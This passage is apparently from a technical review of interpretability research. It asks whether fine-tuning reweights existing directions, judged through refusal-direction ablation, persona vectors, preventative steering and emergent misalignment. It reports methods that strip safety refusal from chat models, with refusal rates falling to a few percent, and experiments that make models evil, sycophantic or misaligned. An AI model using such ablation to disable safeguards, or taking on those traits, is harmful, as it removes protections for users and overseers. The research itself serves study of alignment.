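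Studies of smaller components suggest that chat training both keeps and rewires existing mechanisms. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that neurons linked to refusal already separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models. There they respond to the harmful words themselves, while in chat models they respond at the tokens after the instruction. That looks more like repurposing than reweighting, because the signal already existed but training changed when it appears and what it leads to. *SafeEvo* (2026) traced the components behind refusal in Llama-3-8B during safety training. Over several checkpoints, their similarity to the base model's set gradually fell to about 0.60.

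### What the training data contribute

The final refusal direction also depends on how developers train the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse in three ways. In the first, the models imitated example answers. In the second, they imitated answers that included written reasoning about safety. In the third, called ORPO, they learned to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain imitation and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the data, since ORPO used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods 20,000. Either way, one could not predict the final direction from the base model alone.

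Labunets proposes a reason why refusal so often collapses onto one direction, which is that training sets keep repeating the same openings, such as "I'm sorry". Let oₖ be the vector that the output matrix uses to score token k, and pₖ the probability the model gives that token. If a refusal begins with token r, the gradient of the loss on that token at the last layer is

g = −oᵣ + Σ pₖoₖ

When every refusal begins with the same token, every gradient contains the same term −oᵣ. Gradient descent then pushes the activations of all harmful prompts toward oᵣ, whatever their topic. This is a special case of the earlier argument that similar gradients add up to a nearly constant shift.

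Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank, a count of directions that gives more weight to the strongest ones. For the first tokens alone, it is

stable rank = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

If 80% of refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25. If four openings are equally common, it is 4.

Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. With more varied openings, the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts spread over more directions, and removing the contrastive vector prevented fewer refusals. The single refusal direction therefore results partly from repetitive training data. A steering experiment on the original model cannot show how varied the fine-tuning data will be.

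The evidence about how the original direction arose is weaker. Labunets calculated how one more step of training the finished chat model on refusals would change its activations at a middle layer. The main direction of these changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Training on random English words moved the activations the opposite way. These are hypothetical steps from a model that already refuses, so they may differ from the steps that first taught it to refuse.

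### Fine-tuning after removing the direction

Glass and colleagues removed or weakened the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models and then continued training them. The edit removed the direction completely in the three Llama models, while in Qwen and SOLAR it weakened the direction by an amount that varied across layers.

They then trained all the weights using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 262,144 examples from a general instruction dataset, of which roughly 0.1% (about 260) were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) let the model write its own answers and rewarded those that a separate reward model scored highly. The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused.

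| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

The contrast between SFT and RLHF probably reflects how much each model could learn about refusing. SFT gave the models about 260 refusals to imitate. RLHF used roughly 107,000 prompts. If about 0.1% of them were harmful and the edited model kept refusing those at its starting rate of 6%, it produced only six or seven refusals for RLHF to reinforce. RLHF's learning rate was also a tenth of SFT's. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the methods themselves.

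To find out whether SFT had restored the direction, they measured the weights. For a matrix W that writes to the stream, let w = dᵀW. If the matrix receives an input z, it writes w·z along the refusal direction d. The recovery ratio measures how much of w's original length has returned:

recovery ratio = (‖w after training‖ − ‖w after edit‖) / (‖original w‖ − ‖w after edit‖)

This measure is 0% if the length has stayed where the edit left it and 100% if it has fully returned. For refusal, it averaged 1.0% after SFT (with a maximum of 1.9%) and 0.5% after RLHF.

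Length alone does not show whether w has regained its old pattern, because a vector can grow in a new direction. The reversal fraction therefore measures how much of the edit the training update cancels:

reversal fraction = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

E is the change the edit made to the weights, U is the change training made afterwards, and ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The measure equals 1, or 100%, when training exactly reverses the edit (U = −E). After SFT it averaged 0.27% for refusal, and no run in the study exceeded 0.79%.

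The third measure is the cosine between the original w and the change that training made to w. Its average was 0.071, which means that only about 0.5% of the change's squared norm lay along the old pattern. This figure comes from just six runs, covering the three Llama models and both kinds of training. In those runs the edit had set w to zero, so for each matrix

reversal fraction = recovery ratio × cosine

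A recovery ratio of 1% and a cosine of 0.071 would give a reversal of only 0.07%. The three measures therefore partly reflect the same fact, that training added a small amount of writing along d in a new pattern.

### Did other pathways take over?

Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered refusal through other pathways. This may well be right, but the measurements don't establish it, because they are of the weights and refusal depends on the activations.

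A small change to w can have a large effect if it points along the difference between harmful and harmless inputs. Suppose the original w has length 100, and the inputs from harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by a vector of length 1. If the cosine between w and this difference is 0.01, the matrix originally writes an average of 1 unit more along d on harmful prompts. The edit sets w to zero, and training then adds a vector of length 1 along the difference. This fully restores the extra 1 unit on harmful prompts, yet the recovery ratio is 1%, the cosine is 0.01 and the reversal fraction is 0.01%.

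Gradient descent has some tendency to produce such an update. In the notation used earlier, one plain step changes w by

−η Σ (d·gᵢ)xᵢ

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs xᵢ. If later layers still turn activity along d into refusal, the refusal examples should have unusually large weights. The update would then point toward inputs typical of harmful prompts, and nothing would make it resemble the original w. A low cosine is therefore what one would expect whether or not training revived the direction.

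The example favors this alternative, however. If the cosine between the original w and the harmful-harmless difference had been 0.05, the same update would restore only a fifth of the signal. A matrix that contributed to refusal probably had a cosine well above chance, so partial restoration seems more likely than full restoration. A partial signal might still be enough if later layers also became more sensitive to d.

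In Qwen and SOLAR, the edit had only weakened the direction, so training could have restored it without changing w, because changes in earlier layers could have sent stronger inputs through what remained. These two models regained 85% and 104% of the refusals they had lost, compared with 44% to 62% for the Llama models. Two models are too few to attribute the difference to the type of edit, but one would expect this pattern if the old direction still contributed to refusal.

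Training did affect the deleted direction in the study. Relative to what the original weights wrote along each direction, the SFT update was on average 2.5 times as large along the deleted direction as along random ones. The ratio was 4.1 after RLHF, but refusal did not return, so a larger update along the deleted direction does not by itself restore refusal.

The missing experiment is to measure activity along d in the fine-tuned models, then suppress it and see whether refusal falls again. Glass and colleagues expect the recovered refusals to bypass d, so they predict that refusal would not fall, but they did not test this. Computing a new refusal direction after fine-tuning would be a less reliable check. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that a direction updated during fine-tuning was very unstable, so a low cosine similarity between the new and old directions might reflect poor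 estimation.

Refusal can also work through several directions at once. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to give a model several refusal directions. In each of the three final models, two or three directions each made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests when added alone. Seven or eight were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Ordinary chat training may not produce as many refusal directions.

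If another pathway did take over, it may have existed before the fine-tuning. About 260 examples seem few for building a whole refusal mechanism, and the edited models could presumably still recognise harmful requests and write an apology. SFT might only have strengthened a weaker link between these two abilities. It would then have reweighted an existing mechanism, but through a direction other than the steered one, which fits the broad forecast but not the specific one. Glass and colleagues did not trace the pathway, and they say they cannot tell old circuits from new ones.

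The edited models are also an unusual starting point, because developers normally fine-tune a model whose refusal direction is intact, so training can use it. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited models the same SFT, the average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%, so those models had little left to learn about refusing. A better test of the forecast would start with a base model that seldom refuses, use steering to choose a direction, and then train the model to refuse while tracking activity along that direction.

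## Forecasts made before training with persona vectors

Researchers have come closer to forecasting how fine-tuning will change character traits than how it will change refusal. They extract a vector from the original model, check it by steering, use it to predict how a dataset will change the model, and then train the model on that data. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced this approach with two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

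### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a contrastive vector for a character trait. Anthropic worked mainly with evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). An automated pipeline takes the trait's name and a plain-language description and generates opposing instructions, such as to be cruel or to be kind. The model answers the same questions under both sets of instructions, including what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The vector comes from comparing the answers that show the trait with those that don't.

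Anthropic then checked the vectors by steering models with them. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information.

### Predicting a trait from the training data

Anthropic fine-tuned the models on datasets that induce these traits, sometimes indirectly. For instance, training on wrong answers to maths problems led to evil, sycophantic and hallucinated answers on other subjects. After training, the activation shift along each persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait. This correlation is not a forecast, because measuring the shift requires the fine-tuned model, even though the vector came from the original one.

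The projection difference is a forecast, because it needs only the original model and the training data. For each training prompt, researchers compare the dataset's answer with the answer the original model would have given:

projection difference = average of d·(h on the dataset's answer − h on the model's own answer)

Here d is the unit vector along the persona vector, and h is the activation averaged over the answer. Suppose two datasets have two prompts each, with these projections onto the sycophancy vector:

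| | Dataset's answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, prompt 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Dataset A, prompt 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dataset B, prompt 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Dataset B, prompt 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Dataset B's answers are more sycophantic than A's, with an average projection of 6.5 compared with 4. But the model already answers B's prompts in nearly the same way, so it has little to learn from them. The projection difference is 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the forecast is that A will make the model more sycophantic than B will. To predict how sycophantic the model will become, researchers would also have to fit a line to earlier training runs.

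The projection difference predicted well which of Anthropic's datasets would induce which traits. Anthropic also tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Models trained on the conversations with the highest projection difference showed more of the trait than models trained on a random selection, and those trained on the lowest usually showed less. The pattern remained after a language model filtered out conversations that openly showed the trait. Some of the data the method identified was hard to spot by reading. For example, some requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

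### What the forecast is based on

This forecast comes from the training data. Anthropic used the same sycophancy vector for every dataset, so how well the vector steers cannot explain why one dataset makes a model more sycophantic than another. Successful steering does confirm that the vector controls the trait, which is a good reason to measure the data along it.

Predicting how much a trait will change is also different from predicting how the model will produce it. A forecast that training will make a model much more sycophantic can be correct whether fine-tuning reweights the existing direction, repurposes it or builds a new mechanism.

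A forecast of behaviour may not need the model's activations. In 2026, another group of researchers tried to predict how post-training changes a model's ranking of 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property. They compared predictions from activations, from gradients and from text embeddings, in which a separate model summarises a text as numbers. Most predictions were better than chance, and text embeddings did better than activations for supervised fine-tuning. Embeddings contain no information about the mechanisms of the model in training, so their success can't be evidence that training reused those mechanisms. But on a narrow dataset of buggy code, the embeddings failed to predict the changes, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with them.

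The group called its results somewhat inconclusive. Many of the values rise and fall with how often a model refuses, so a method that detected only a change in refusal could predict much of the new ranking. The group's method also failed on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers to harmful requests. The model became less safe because even the preferred answers were much less safe than what it would have written itself. The preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, which had suggested the opposite result. The projection difference avoids this mistake by using the model's own answers as the baseline.

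The projection difference does not account for the training method, which also matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Low-rank LoRA shifted the model's activations toward a direction for misalignment (cosine 0.17 at rank 1), and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning shifted them slightly away from that direction (cosine −0.10), and 0.3% of its answers were misaligned. A forecast based on the original model and the data would be the same for both runs, so it could not have predicted this difference.

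### Preventative steering

Anthropic also used persona vectors to stop models from learning unwanted traits. Preventative steering adds the vector for a trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Although the vector pushes the model towards the trait, the models largely kept their good behaviour when fine-tuned on data that would otherwise have changed it. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell little or not at all.

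Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. The added vector already supplies the change that the data call for, so training has less reason to build it into the weights. In the simplest version of this account, the data favour a shift of t along the persona vector, steering supplies α, and the weights learn the rest:

shift learned by the weights = t − α

The table applies this to four cases, with invented numbers.

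| Training data | Steering during training | t | α | Shift learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induce the trait | None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Induce the trait | Toward the trait | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Neutral | Toward the trait | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Induce the trait | Away from the trait | 4 | −4 | 8 |

Later experiments fit the last two rows. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two datasets that don't induce the traits: correct medical answers and answers the model wrote itself. With preventative steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, as expected if the weights had learned to cancel the added vector.

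Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from misalignment while training it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average over three runs. Steering along random directions left the share at 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the chosen direction. They had taken that direction from misaligned answers, so it was not available before training.

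Drake and Eberstadt also found that steering toward misalignment during training on insecure code did not make the model misaligned. They conclude that misalignment involves more than movement along one direction. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because the formula also predicts that steering toward a trait during training leaves less of it for the weights to learn.

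### Would training have used the same direction?

With Chen and Arditi's neutral datasets, preventative steering, which adds a vector during training, can lower a trait even when the data do not push toward it. A lower score is therefore not enough to show that the vector removed the need to learn the trait, or that training would otherwise have moved the activations along that vector.

Preventative steering could also work if training would otherwise have built a new mechanism. Suppose fine-tuning would have taught a model to flatter users through a new detector for signs of insecurity. If the added vector makes the model flatter everyone during training, the flattering answers in the training data are already likely, so the gradient that would have built the detector is smaller and the model may never learn it. Steering removes the need to strengthen an existing mechanism in the same way,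 so we can't infer from its success which kind of mechanism training would have used.

The vector may also affect things other than its trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied preventative steering at a single layer in three models, two of which Anthropic had used. Fine-tuning on data that induce hallucination also made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests. The table shows the effects of preventative steering with the hallucination vector at the highest strength.

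| Model | Hallucination score after steering | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. One explanation is that the vector partly represents a general willingness to answer, which is involved in both answering harmful requests and making up facts. Hallucination remained common, perhaps because a vector at one layer supplied too little of the change. Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and brought hallucination down to its original level. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not compare the vector with random vectors.

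Chen and Arditi's main experiment shows that a persona vector can account for only part of what a model learns. They taught a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Accuracy still reached 79% with enough preventative steering to keep hallucination at its original level. Subtracting the vector after ordinary training also removed the extra hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. Since the model could learn most of the facts without hallucinating more, a forecast based on the hallucination vector might correctly predict the extra hallucination but miss the knowledge the training was meant to add.

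### Blocking the direction during training

A stricter test blocks the direction during training without supplying the behaviour. If the model can easily learn the trait another way, it should still learn it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a small set of directions extracted before fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and again after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activation reflected how the prompt had described the speaker.

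Steering with these directions made up to 45.4% of the original model's answers misaligned while at least 98% stayed coherent, and a random vector of equal length had no such effect. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. This fell to 0% when Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout training, whereas removing random directions gave 27.5%.

This is stronger evidence than preventative steering provides that training depended on directions the original model already had. But with those directions blocked, the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give. It may have been unable to represent a reckless adviser at all. If so, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model could learn the narrow task another way. The random directions also probably carried less of the model's normal activity, so removing them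 would do less damage.

Removing the directions after ordinary training reduced misalignment by only 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%), below the one-half threshold suggested earlier for reweighting. The directions seem to have been important for learning the behaviour, but the trained model could produce much of it without them. A forecast that training would only make these directions more active would be at best partly right.

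Nadaf also used the gradient to forecast the effects of training on insecure code. Before training, Nadaf calculated how the first update would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to 75 groups of questions. The predicted changes correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes over as many as 375 training steps. Much of this success came from identifying questions on which any training would change the model's preference, including training on the same code presented as educational. The method does not use steering, and it predicts where behaviour will change without identifying the mechanism.

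### Steering with the training data

In one method, steering does make the forecast. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations at the last token of each training example and added the result to the untrained model's activations at every layer. They then asked the steered model the questions they planned to ask after fine-tuning. The datasets were meant to instil a preference for something that their text never openly favoured, such as pandas. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

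| Preference | Original model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but predicted only about a seventh of the increase, and the New York City forecast had the wrong direction. Increasing the steering strength would not have fixed the Reagan forecast, since in a separate test the model began to write repetitive nonsense at a strength of about 3.

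Even the close forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A real forecast would have to fix the strength before training. The average activation also contains everything the examples have in common, including their format, because the method doesn't subtract the model's own answers. The method took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, so testing a fixed-strength version on many more preferences would take relatively little computing time.

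### Persona vectors from early pretraining

To predict reweighting, a persona vector should exist before fine-tuning and still work afterwards. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour vectors at 17 points in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Early models cannot follow instructions to adopt a character, so the researchers described a person named Alex and had the model continue the text.

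Usable persona vectors existed after only 0.22% of pretraining, although humour developed much later than evil. Vectors from early pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the base model's refusal direction had little effect after chat training. Most of the persona-vector results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

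Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the personas and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. The transfer results support part of this, since later layers evidently still respond to the old directions. But preference training made steering toward evil and sycophancy less effective. If training had only reweighted the personas, the same push would have had the same effect, unless the model started further from the trait. The study also did not measure whether post-training moved activations along the vectors, so training could have changed the trait through a different direction while the old one remained usable.

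### An audit of 53 traits

Most work on persona vectors covers only a few traits, too few to compare steerable traits with others, as a test of the steering forecast requires. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, including styles of therapy, teaching and working as an agent. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 and sorted the traits into three groups:

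- **Natural:** the model scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds at most 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the model scores below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the model scores below 70 and steering adds little, or the researchers cannot extract a usable vector.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were intractable, not counting evil, for which the model refused to write examples. Steering worked best for exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and sycophancy, and barely changed traits the models already showed, such as resourcefulness.

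The unsteered score alone predicted about 90% of these labels. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the labels are defined partly by that score. This definition also means that the natural traits cannot help test the steering forecast, since neither steering nor fine-tuning has much room to increase them. Without them, Qwen3-8B has 28 steerable traits to compare with only one intractable trait.

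Even the label "intractable" can depend on how researchers obtained the vector. Refusals by gpt-oss-20b had prevented the usual extraction of an evil vector. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted one from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. The original model's evil score reached 62 at the best layer and strength, so its later layers could already turn this vector into evil answers. A forecaster relying on the usual extraction would have recorded a steering failure, even though fine-tuning may well have reweighted an existing direction.

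Zeng and colleagues did not fine-tune the models or compare their vectors with random ones, and they leave open whether the labels would still apply after fine-tuning. Their inventory could supply the behaviours for a proper test if researchers added more traits that are hard to steer and trained the same models on each trait.
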